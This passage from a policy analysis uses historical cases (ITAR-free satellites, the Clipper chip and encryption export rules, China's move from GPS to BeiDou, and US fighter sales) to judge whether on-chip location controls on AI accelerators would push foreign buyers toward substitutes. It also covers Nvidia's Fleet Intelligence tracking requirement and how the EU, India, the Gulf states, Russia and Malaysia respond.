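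The French manufacturer Alcatel Space, later part of Thales Alenia Space, began marketing "ITAR-free" satellites in 2002. They appealed to customers mainly because they could be launched on Chinese rockets, which US rules forbade for satellites with American parts. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The First Barrier* estimates that one Chinese launch bid was as much as 40 per cent below Western prices. The first ITAR-free satellite went up on a Chinese rocket in April 2005, six years after the rule change. Alcatel managed this so quickly because it already built satellites and only had to replace the American components in an existing design.

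An executive at Com Dev, a Canadian parts maker, told Via Satellite's *ITAR* (2008) that the company had also reduced its dependence on American suppliers because licensing delays were "unacceptable". According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, a European study of ITAR's effects led to the redesign of a star tracker, which a satellite uses to find its orientation, to replace American components with French ones. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), 257 American organisations said that export controls had encouraged foreigners to avoid US space products or design them out. In answer to a separate question, 128 said the controls had helped to create foreign competitors.

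The ITAR-free satellite still contained some controlled American parts. Thales Alenia Space dropped the label in 2013 and said its American suppliers had been misclassifying controlled parts since about 2000, SpaceNews reported. One supplier, Aeroflex, had shipped 100 custom chips to France for the same satellite model, and some of these later flew on Chinese rockets. Aeroflex agreed to an $8 million penalty, according to SpaceNews. A company that sells a "neutral" AI accelerator could also find that it contains controlled parts.

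Chinese satellite operators had stronger reasons to switch, because the US export rules amounted to a ban for them. The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* reports that they ordered no satellites subject to those rules after 1999 and placed at least six orders with European and Israeli suppliers. China also developed its own satellite platform, the DFH-4, and sold satellites based on it to Nigeria and Venezuela. Nigeria's satellite failed in orbit in 2008, 18 months after launch, and China replaced it in 2011.

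### The dispute over American market share

The American share of the satellite market fell after 1999 by every common measure, but the size of the fall varies.

| Measure of the US share | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue from satellite manufacturing | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, all orbits | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
| Commercial communications satellites launched, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |
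| Geostationary satellites, by main contractor | 68% (1995–99) | 58% (2000–06) |
| Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (before 1999) | 50% (since 1999) |

The figures by main contractor come from Van Atta and colleagues, and the fall from 83 to 50 per cent comes from The Space Review. The other figures come from the Air Force Research Laboratory.

The geostationary figures are the most useful. Geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator, made up most of the export market. In the late 1990s American companies also built dozens of small satellites for low-orbit telephone networks such as Iridium, which raised the US share until those networks were complete. Two separate counts that exclude these small satellites show the US share falling by ten percentage points. That is a reasonable upper estimate of the market share American manufacturers could have lost because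 of ITAR, unless something else was raising their share at the same time.

Timing weakens the case further. Companies record revenue in the year of launch, which The Space Review puts 20 to 30 months after the order. Orders signed just after the March 1999 transfer would have appeared in revenue between November 2000 and September 2001. But the US share of revenue had already averaged only 52 per cent in 1999–2001, down from 63 per cent in the three years before. Most of that fall must have come from satellites ordered under the looser rules. The Los Angeles Times' *Satellite-Export Curbs Hurting U.S. Makers, Study Says* describes research that attributed a 30-point drop in 2000 alone mainly to the new controls. If the researchers counted launches, they blamed the controls for decisions that customers had made before the rules changed.

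Van Atta and colleagues found no conclusive evidence that the rules had a major effect on competitiveness. European companies had entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s, and so few satellites are launched each year that the US share swung from 37 per cent in 2005 to 75 per cent in 2006. They found only one major customer that left American manufacturers for good, Telesat of Canada, which had bought 15 American satellites before 1999 and then bought three from the European company Astrium. The Space Review also lists Arabsat, a Middle Eastern operator, as having left its usual American builder, but Van Atta and colleagues say Arabsat had never bought an American satellite.

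Hoffner adds that the telecommunications crash of the early 2000s hurt American companies badly, and that the US share was back up to 69 per cent in 2013, while ITAR still applied. That recovery is hard to reconcile with a lasting loss of customers, although the share might have been even higher without the rules.

Estimates of lost sales vary just as much. The Aerospace Industries Association, a trade group, put them at $20.8 billion between 1999 and 2009, or about $2 billion a year, according to the news report *AIA*. Two government surveys produced lower estimates, even though they covered other space products as well as satellites. The Air Force Research Laboratory's estimate comes to $588 million a year, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's comes to between $250 million and $500 million a year for 2009–12.

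Van Atta and colleagues nevertheless thought that the controls had "likely spurred" foreign governments to develop their own industries. A government can pay for a French star tracker because it dislikes ITAR even while American companies win most satellite contracts, so market share alone would not show that investment.

### Encryption and the Clipper chip

The Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in 1993, had a control built into the hardware itself. It encrypted telephone calls, but the government kept a copy of each chip's key, split between two agencies. Every call carried a short data field that let investigators with legal authority combine the two halves and listen. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze showed that a user could forge this field and keep the encryption while preventing the government from listening. Using Clipper was voluntary, few people bought it,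 and the plan failed within a few years, so foreign companies had no need to build a replacement.

Export rules had a larger effect. According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, before 1996 the State Department treated encryption with keys longer than 40 bits as a munition. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, so a 56-bit key takes 65,536 times as long to guess as a 40-bit one. From late 1996 companies could export 56-bit products if they submitted a plan to add key recovery, which would give the authorities access to the keys. Foreign buyers therefore had reason to worry that an American product might be weak or might have a back door.

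The German company Brokat shows how fast competitors could respond. It sold banks stronger encryption than they could get in American web browsers. Within about four years it had 250 employees and half of the European internet banking market, according to a 1998 report by advisers to the US government that Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) quote in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. By then most of Brokat's revenue came from banking software, so weak encryption had cost American companies sales in a much larger market than encryption. But the lead was brief, and Brokat went bankrupt in 2001 after the technology crash.

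The same advisers reported that governments and security companies often told foreign customers that all American encryption products had a back door, though most did not. The policy of promoting key recovery had damaged trust even in products without it, and Nvidia later faced a similar problem over the H20. The advisers suspected that some of the foreign critics had deliberately misread the policy.

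Hoffman and colleagues counted 805 foreign encryption products from 35 countries in 1999, up 22 per cent in about 17 months. Substitutes were plentiful, but the count does not show how well they sold or why companies made them. The internet was growing quickly and would have created demand even without US export controls. The researchers did not update their 1997 count of 963 American products, so the survey cannot show whether foreign products grew faster. An industry group that opposed the controls helped to pay for the survey. An official US study in 1996 found that American software still dominated world markets. The study also found that customers who could not judge the strength of encryption sometimes chose foreign products that merely looked stronger.

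Washington relaxed its encryption export rules in January 2000, as the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001) describes. American companies continued to lead in software. Encryption was easy to copy because its methods were public and a small team could write a product without a factory.

### China after the Snowden disclosures

In 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked documents about American surveillance. Some described agents intercepting shipments of network equipment to install spying tools. This was evidence that American agencies had already tampered with ordinary commercial products.

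The Wall Street Journal's *China Declares a New Foe* (2014) cites experts who said the friction had hurt Cisco's and IBM's sales in China. In May 2014 China banned Windows 8 from new government computers and announced security inspections of important technology products. Global Voices notes that the inspectors could also bar products that might create a monopoly, which had more to do with competition than with spying.

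Other evidence suggests that Snowden's disclosures strengthened an existing policy. A manager at a Chinese inspection company said in Tech Wire Asia's *China sets up new battle over computer security* that an unpublished 2008 directive already favoured domestic security products for classified systems. Someone at the government procurement centre told the South China Morning Post that the main objection to Windows 8 was its price.

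China also found some products much harder to replace than others, and even proven spying did not make the difficult substitutions quick. The Wall Street Journal's experts thought China lacked the skills to make high-end servers and certain kinds of software, and that government offices would struggle without Microsoft Office. Eight years later, state companies still used foreign software, and Document 79 told them to replace it by 2027, 14 years after the leaks.

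### Buyers who stayed

Critics of on-chip controls can easily find a few technologies in which foreign control led to a substitute, because they have many to choose from. American combat aircraft are the best-known counterexample. European air forces began receiving F-16s in 1979, and many have since bought the F-35, although buyers have known for decades that they would depend on the US government for spare parts and software updates. Without these, an F-35 would gradually become less useful, though no public evidence shows that the US government can switch one off remotely.

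Some countries turned to domestic or joint fighter programmes after the United States cut off supplies, but they still imported the engine, the most difficult component. In 1990 the United States stopped delivering F-16s that Pakistan had already paid for, because of Pakistan's nuclear programme. Pakistan then developed the JF-17 with China. The JF-17 first flew in 2003 with a Russian engine, and Pakistan ordered more F-16s in 2006. The United States removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 after Turkey bought Russian air defence missiles. Turkey's own fighter, the Kaan, first flew in 2024 with American engines.

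Israel cancelled its Lavi fighter in 1987, largely because of the cost, and bought more American F-16s instead. Britain has relied on American-made missiles for its nuclear submarines since 1968, although it makes its own warheads. Countries seem willing to accept a great deal of foreign control when they trust the supplier and the alternative is very expensive.

Most of these buyers are American allies, so their patience is weak evidence about China. Chinese GPS users are a better counterexample. Their government distrusted the United States and had been planning an alternative since 1983, yet for nearly three decades almost everyone in the country used the American signal. A country can distrust a foreign supplier and still depend on it for a long time when the product is cheap and good.

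### What the cases have in common

| Case | Type of control | Use or fear | Local capability at the start | Difficulty of substitution | Time to a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPM and China | Embedded, with no known way to switch it off | Fear | Good | Low | About 5 years |
| GPS and China | Embedded | Signal blurred until 2000; fear of denial | Weak | High | 20 years for a region, 37 for the world |
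| GPS and Europe | Embedded | Signal blurred until 2000; fear of denial | Strong | High | 14 years |
| Satellites and Europe | Sales restriction | Use | Strong | Moderate | 6 years, with some US parts |
| Encryption in the 1990s | Sales restriction, plus proposed government access to keys | Restriction in use; fear of back doors | Strong | Low | About 4 years |
| US equipment and China after 2013 | Hidden access | Use | Mixed | Low to high, depending on the product | 14 years planned for state software |
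| US combat aircraft | Sales restriction, plus control of parts and updates | Mostly fear | Usually weak | Very high | Most buyers did not try |

The substitution times run from the first proposal or rule, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, embedded controls did not produce faster substitution than sales restrictions. Local capability and technical difficulty explain the speed better than the type of control does. Brokat and Alcatel moved quickly because they already had the necessary skills. China took decades to develop BeiDou, even though the United States was degrading the GPS signal for much of that time.

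The embedded cases suggest that governments will pay for a backup without giving up the original. China and the EU both spent billions on navigation systems while their citizens went on using GPS. There are few cases, and other policies shaped all of them, so these patterns are weak evidence of what would happen with AI chips.

### The closest case and its limits

China's replacement of GPS with BeiDou is the closest parallel to its situation with AI accelerators. GPS was the better product and widely used, Washington could interfere with it after users had come to depend on it, and building BeiDou took large sums of public money. The TPM is physically more like an on-chip control, but it was so easy to copy that its history is a poor guide to accelerators. Satellite export controls provide the best evidence of how foreign customers might respond to the paperwork of location verification.

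The comparison with BeiDou fails on manufacturing. China needed about 35 satellites and could build each one slowly and at great expense, whereas AI accelerators must be made by the million. IDC expects the Chinese market to take roughly 4.8 million accelerators in 2026. If China made all of them, and each cost $5,000 more than a foreign equivalent, the extra cost would be $24 billion that year, three times the price of the entire BeiDou upgrade.

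China could also buy the BeiDou parts it found hardest to make. When its own atomic clocks were unreliable, a Swiss company supplied others. The nearest equivalents for accelerators are advanced lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory, and export bans block China's access to both.

BeiDou's engineers were also trying to match a technology that improved more slowly than AI chips do. A satellite that locates a ship to within 10 metres remains useful after GPS improves to 3 metres, but an accelerator loses value when competitors can train the same model on newer chips for half the cost. A phone can also use BeiDou and GPS together at almost no extra expense, whereas a company that moves from Nvidia to Huawei has to pay engineers to rewrite its software. BeiDou took 34 years even without these obstacles, so a sense of danger in Beijing will not by itself produce an independent supply of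 AI chips quickly, though China's government has far more money to spend on the attempt than it had in the 1980s.

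## Buyers outside China

Most countries that use American AI accelerators could not afford a project on the scale of BeiDou. If on-chip controls made them distrust American chips, they could try to build their own, buy Chinese ones or accept the controls. Only building their own would bring them closer to self-sufficiency. If Huawei has chips to spare, buying from it would instead help China's self-sufficiency, by bringing Huawei more revenue and more programmers who write software for its chips.

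### The dispute over foreign customers' trust

US chip companies warn that tracking would drive foreign customers away. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), issued on 3 March, opposes "blanket mandates" for on-chip mechanisms it describes as untested and possibly infeasible. It warns that rushing such mandates into law could undermine global trust in American chips.

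Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council made the argument more fully that month in DQIndia's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. Flynn considers foreign worries about American technology unfounded but increasingly common, and expects Chinese companies to advertise their products as "tracking-free". Flynn also objects that the latest bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which could let the US government see what tasks a chip was running. That would be much more intrusive than a location check.

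TechNet, another trade group, argues that the belief that Americans can see into a country's computing could cause a backlash, even if nobody read any user data. Governments might then require locally controlled hardware. TechNet also points out that some secure data centres have no outside connection and could not answer continuous location checks. Those sites are likely to belong to the government and military customers who worry most about foreign control.

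Neither Flynn nor TechNet names a customer that has refused an accelerator because of tracking. Flynn's examples are countries that want to replace American software with open-source alternatives or have banned some of it from government use. No chip-tracking law existed at the time, so they show that there was already some distrust, but not how much tracking would add to it.

Supporters reply that tracking would increase exports. Senator Tom Cotton (2026) and another sponsor of the Chip Security Act wrote to the commerce secretary on 20 March that new methods of preventing diversion would let American companies sell "with greater peace of mind and open new markets". CNAS had argued that officials who can check where chips end up have less reason to refuse a sale. Six companies that track shipments of sensitive technology, and may gain business from the law, made a similar case to congressional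 leaders in June, according to ProPakistani's *US to Location Track AI Chips to Prevent China Exports* (2026).

The supporters' argument depends on Commerce using the information to approve more sales, but the Congressional Budget Office expects the Act to lead to more refusals. Both could happen, since a location check could clear an honest buyer in Malaysia and expose a shell company there.

### Whether Huawei could supply them

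A buyer who distrusts Nvidia still needs another supplier. Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* raised the possibility that tracking would make Huawei a more viable choice for foreign governments, but judged Chinese suppliers far behind in quality and scale.

Huawei's early attempts to export accelerators were small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 units of Huawei's Ascend hardware, and the government distanced itself from the project within days. That July, Bloomberg reported that Huawei had offered a few thousand older Ascend chips to potential customers in the Gulf and Thailand without completing a sale. The Commerce Department had warned in May that using Ascend chips could violate US export rules, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology.

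Huawei has expanded since then, and outsiders have underestimated it before. Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, but IDC later counted 812,000 shipped in China. IDC's figure may include less powerful cards and processors that Huawei had stockpiled. Chinese companies were still short of chips in the autumn of 2026, however, so Huawei could fill a large export order only by cutting deliveries at home.

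In the first half of 2026, Huawei shipped accelerators in China at a rate of about 1.14 million a year. A preliminary agreement in 2025 would have let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips annually. Supplying that many would take 44 per cent of Huawei's Chinese shipments, and more if the customer needed several Ascend chips to replace each Nvidia chip. An order for 3,000 would take about a quarter of 1 per cent. Huawei could therefore equip a government data centre in a small country, especially if Beijing wanted a diplomatic success, but it could not replace Nvidia across the Gulf or South-East Asia.

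### RISC-V

Several governments that want their own processors have turned to RISC-V, an open instruction set that anyone may use without paying. An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers or fetching a value from memory. Programmers' tools translate software into those commands, so a program runs only on processors that can carry them out. Arm charges for its instruction set, while Intel and AMD control the one in most PCs. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, began RISC-V in 2010. The organisation that maintains it moved its legal home from the United States to Switzerland in 2020 because some members feared American trade restrictions.

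A country that uses RISC-V does not have to worry that a foreign company will withdraw its licence for the instruction set, the list of commands a chip can carry out. But engineers still have to design circuits that carry out those commands, usually with American design software, and a factory has to manufacture them. An AI accelerator also needs high-bandwidth memory. Most of an accelerator's arithmetic takes place in specialised units whose performance depends much more on the design, the factory and the memory than on the instruction set. RISC-V also does not supply a replacement for the AI libraries in CUDA.

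RISC-V does not rule out on-chip controls. Nvidia builds 10 to 40 small RISC-V processors into each of its chips to manage functions such as power and security. A manufacturer could use a processor like these to check the chip's location or operating licence. RISC-V's instruction set is public, but the firmware that uses it can be secret.

### The European Union

The EU has the strongest technical base of the four buyers considered here. The lithography company ASML is Dutch, and the Belgian research centre imec develops manufacturing methods for the leading chipmakers. The main public accelerator effort is DARE, a €240 million project that began in 2025 to develop RISC-V processors for supercomputers and AI. Axelera AI of the Netherlands is designing DARE's AI processor, and Openchip of Spain is designing another accelerator.

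Europe lacks the factories to make such chips in large numbers. The most advanced plant in the EU, in Ireland, belongs to Intel, an American company that cancelled a larger one in Germany in 2025. TSMC's joint venture in Dresden will make older kinds of chip. Europe has no major producer of high-bandwidth memory. In 2025 the European Court of Auditors predicted that the EU would have 11.7 per cent of the world chip market in 2030, against an official target of 20 per cent. Europe's flagship supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

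European governments have recent reasons to want independence from US technology. The US chip rules of January 2025 would have capped chip imports by 17 of the 27 EU member states, although Washington withdrew the rules before they took effect. In May 2025, the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court reportedly lost access to a Microsoft email account after US sanctions, though Microsoft said it had not stopped serving the court. *EU's push for cloud sovereignty draws fragmentation warnings* (Chang, 2026) describes a faster EU effort to rely less on foreign suppliers of cloud services, AI and chips.

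*Data dive* (Adshead, 2026) connects the new European and British measures with evidence that the United States could use an AI "kill switch". Europeans already feared being cut off, although no US law at the time required a kill switch in an accelerator. A compulsory on-chip control would strengthen the case for funding projects like DARE. It would do little for many years to fix Europe's lack of chip factories, and European developers would probably keep buying American chips in the meantime.

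### India

India's government wants a domestic accelerator but is much further from having one. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the electronics minister, said in early 2025 that India would have its own high-end GPU within three to five years. The state computing centre C-DAC released a RISC-V processor called DHRUV64 in December 2025, but it is a two-core, 1 GHz chip meant for general computing and does not compete with AI accelerators.

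India's first large commercial chip factory, which Tata is building in Gujarat with the Taiwanese company Powerchip, will make chips at 28 nanometres and above. The leading manufacturers reached 28 nanometres around 2011. India has many experienced chip engineers, so an Indian company could design a modern accelerator, but it would have to send the design to a factory abroad.

India's government usually presents its chip programme as a way to achieve economic self-reliance and secure supply. The January 2025 US rules would have capped India's chip imports too. In July 2025, Microsoft suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, after the EU imposed sanctions on it. This was closer to remote disablement than an import cap is. Microsoft restored the services about a week later, after Nayara went to court.

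For now, India is buying foreign chips. Its national AI programme had arranged access to about 38,000 GPUs by late 2025, mostly from Nvidia. India also distrusts Huawei, the obvious alternative, and left it out of its 5G trials in 2021. A kill switch in American chips might lead India to spend more public money on its own chip designers, but it is unlikely to persuade the government to buy from Huawei.

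### The Gulf states

Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates have the money for a chip industry but have mostly spent it on access to American accelerators. Their main AI companies, Humain in Saudi Arabia and G42 in the Emirates, build data centres around chips from Nvidia and other US designers. Abu Dhabi's sovereign fund Mubadala owns most of GlobalFoundries, a large contract chipmaker, but the company's factories are in the United States, Germany and Singapore, and it stopped developing the most advanced processes in 2018.

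When Gulf leaders speak of "sovereign AI", they mainly mean data centres on their own territory and under their own laws. They also want an industry that can outlast oil. Neither aim requires domestic AI chips as long as the United States keeps selling its own to the Gulf.

Gulf buyers have accepted conditions to secure American chips. G42 began removing Chinese hardware in 2023 to reassure its American partners. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, provided they met strict security and reporting requirements.

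Two wealthy governments that could have approached Huawei chose supervised American chips, which is the best support so far for Cotton's argument that oversight can open markets. The approvals are an imperfect test, because they were also part of a wider diplomatic and investment deal, and ordinary reporting is less intrusive than an operating licence.

### Russia

Russia has the strongest motive to become self-sufficient in chips but is the least able to do it. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies banned advanced chip sales to the country, and TSMC stopped making processors for the Russian designers MCST and Baikal Electronics. The Moscow company Module designs processors for neural networks, but Russia has no factory that can make a modern accelerator.

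Mikron, Russia's main chipmaker, works mostly at 90 nanometres and above. In 2024 an official announced the first Russian lithography machine, which prints features of 350 nanometres, a level the industry reached in the mid-1990s. Russian companies have therefore relied on chips shipped through third countries. At the start of 2025 Vladimir Putin ordered the government and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads much of Russia's AI work, to cooperate with China on AI.

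American on-chip controls would hardly change Russia's motives, since the Russian government already knows that Washington wants to deny it chips. Location checks could still reduce smuggling, which would leave Russian developers with less computing power or make them depend more on China.

### How Fleet Intelligence works

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neocloud" providers outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, which verifies the identity and location of its chips. Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out AI accelerators, unlike Amazon or Microsoft, whose cloud businesses are much broader. The tool is meant to support audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security.

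The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. According to Nvidia's technical description, the agent collects data on the chips' temperature, power use, errors and workload levels and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. The agent also runs remote attestation on each chip, daily or on request, and an Nvidia server returns a pass or a fail.

Fleet Intelligence offers attestation on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Nvidia's description does not explain how the location check works. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the check uses server data and communication delays, which suggests a version of the timing method. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that the check can show which country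 a chip is in.

The agent is read-only and cannot change the server's settings, so it is not a kill switch. It runs on the server and relies on the key inside the chip. If the owner deleted it, Nvidia would notice that the chips had stopped reporting, but the chips would presumably keep working. The obvious penalty would be for Nvidia to refuse the customer's next order.

Fleet Intelligence gives Nvidia more information than a simple timing check would. Workload and power data can show how busy a data centre is, though not which model it is training. A government worried about American visibility into its infrastructure therefore has more reason to object to Fleet Intelligence than to a timing check. But Nvidia publishes the agent's source code, so a suspicious customer can check what it collects. Chinese experts complained that outsiders could not inspect the H20's drivers and firmware.

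### Who has to use it

As worded, the requirement covers only non-US neoclouds, not American companies with data centres abroad or foreign governments and businesses that run chips for their own use. Nvidia's statement on the tool includes no start date or penalty. Nvidia puts current coverage at more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is less than a twentieth of the 2.2 million accelerators it shipped to China alone in 2025, by IDC's count.

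The location feature was optional when Nvidia introduced it in 2025. By early November 2026, providers in South-East Asia had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia cloud partners, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Later that month, Nvidia extended the requirement to neoclouds everywhere outside the United States.

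Nvidia was under political pressure. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reported that Jensen Huang was about to answer congressional questions about export controls. Foreign officials who fear that a location check could become a kill switch can now point out that an optional feature became compulsory in about a year without any new law.

### The first reactions

The clearest reaction from a business came from Richard Rudometkin, a vice president of International Computer Concepts, an Illinois reseller with its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, quotes him as calling the new US restrictions "another hurdle" that might slow down business with honest customers. But if promising to install Fleet Intelligence helped get sales approved, he said, "by all means, we're going to do it."

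Governments in the region were reacting to a heavier measure, the Commerce Department's November rule on chips in overseas data centres. Martin reports that the rule requires licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. On 16 November, Singapore's government said it did not condone companies using their association with the country to evade other countries' laws (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Two days later, Malaysia told its data centres to follow the American rules (CNA, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

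CNA puts investment in Malaysia's data centres at nearly $100 billion since 2021. Mustaffa (2026), in *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, reports 123.5 billion ringgit of data-centre and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026. A country with this much at stake may accept American oversight even if it resents it.

On 1 December, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that the authorities could not enforce the US rules without knowing who the customers were, and asked Washington for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips (The News International, *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list*, 2026). Malaysia might therefore welcome location data if Nvidia or Washington shared it, but under the current arrangement the data is used for American audits.

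### What the requirement could reveal

South-East Asia will be a poor place to measure the effect of Fleet Intelligence in the coming months, because a Malaysian neocloud that buys fewer Nvidia chips this winter may simply be unable to get them. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia (AFP, in Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Shipping AI Servers To Four Southeast Asian Nations*, 2026). Cloud providers have 90 days to obtain licences (Free Press Journal, *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*).

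Europe offers a better comparison. European neoclouds have to use the tool, while American neoclouds with data centres in the same countries apparently do not. If the two groups' Nvidia orders had been growing at the same rate before the requirement, any gap that opened over the next year would be a first estimate of the sales lost to tracking. A researcher would need data on orders as well as deliveries, because Nvidia decides who gets scarce chips.

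Where the lost orders went would also matter. A European company that switched to AMD to avoid Nvidia's tracking would still depend on American technology, and the Chip Security Act could remove that option by covering AMD's chips as well. Orders placed with Huawei would support the critics' warning about Chinese competition, while orders placed with Axelera would help Europe's own chip designers.

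Resale prices could provide further evidence. If customers object to attestation in particular, used Hopper chips should hold their value better than their performance alone would justify. The effect would have to be large to be noticeable, since Blackwell chips are also faster and use less energy for the same work.

Neoclouds are among the customers least able to refuse tracking, because their business depends on getting Nvidia's newest chips and Nvidia has invested in several of them. If many of them left anyway, that would be strong evidence that tracking drives buyers away, but their staying would be weak evidence of how a foreign defence ministry would respond.
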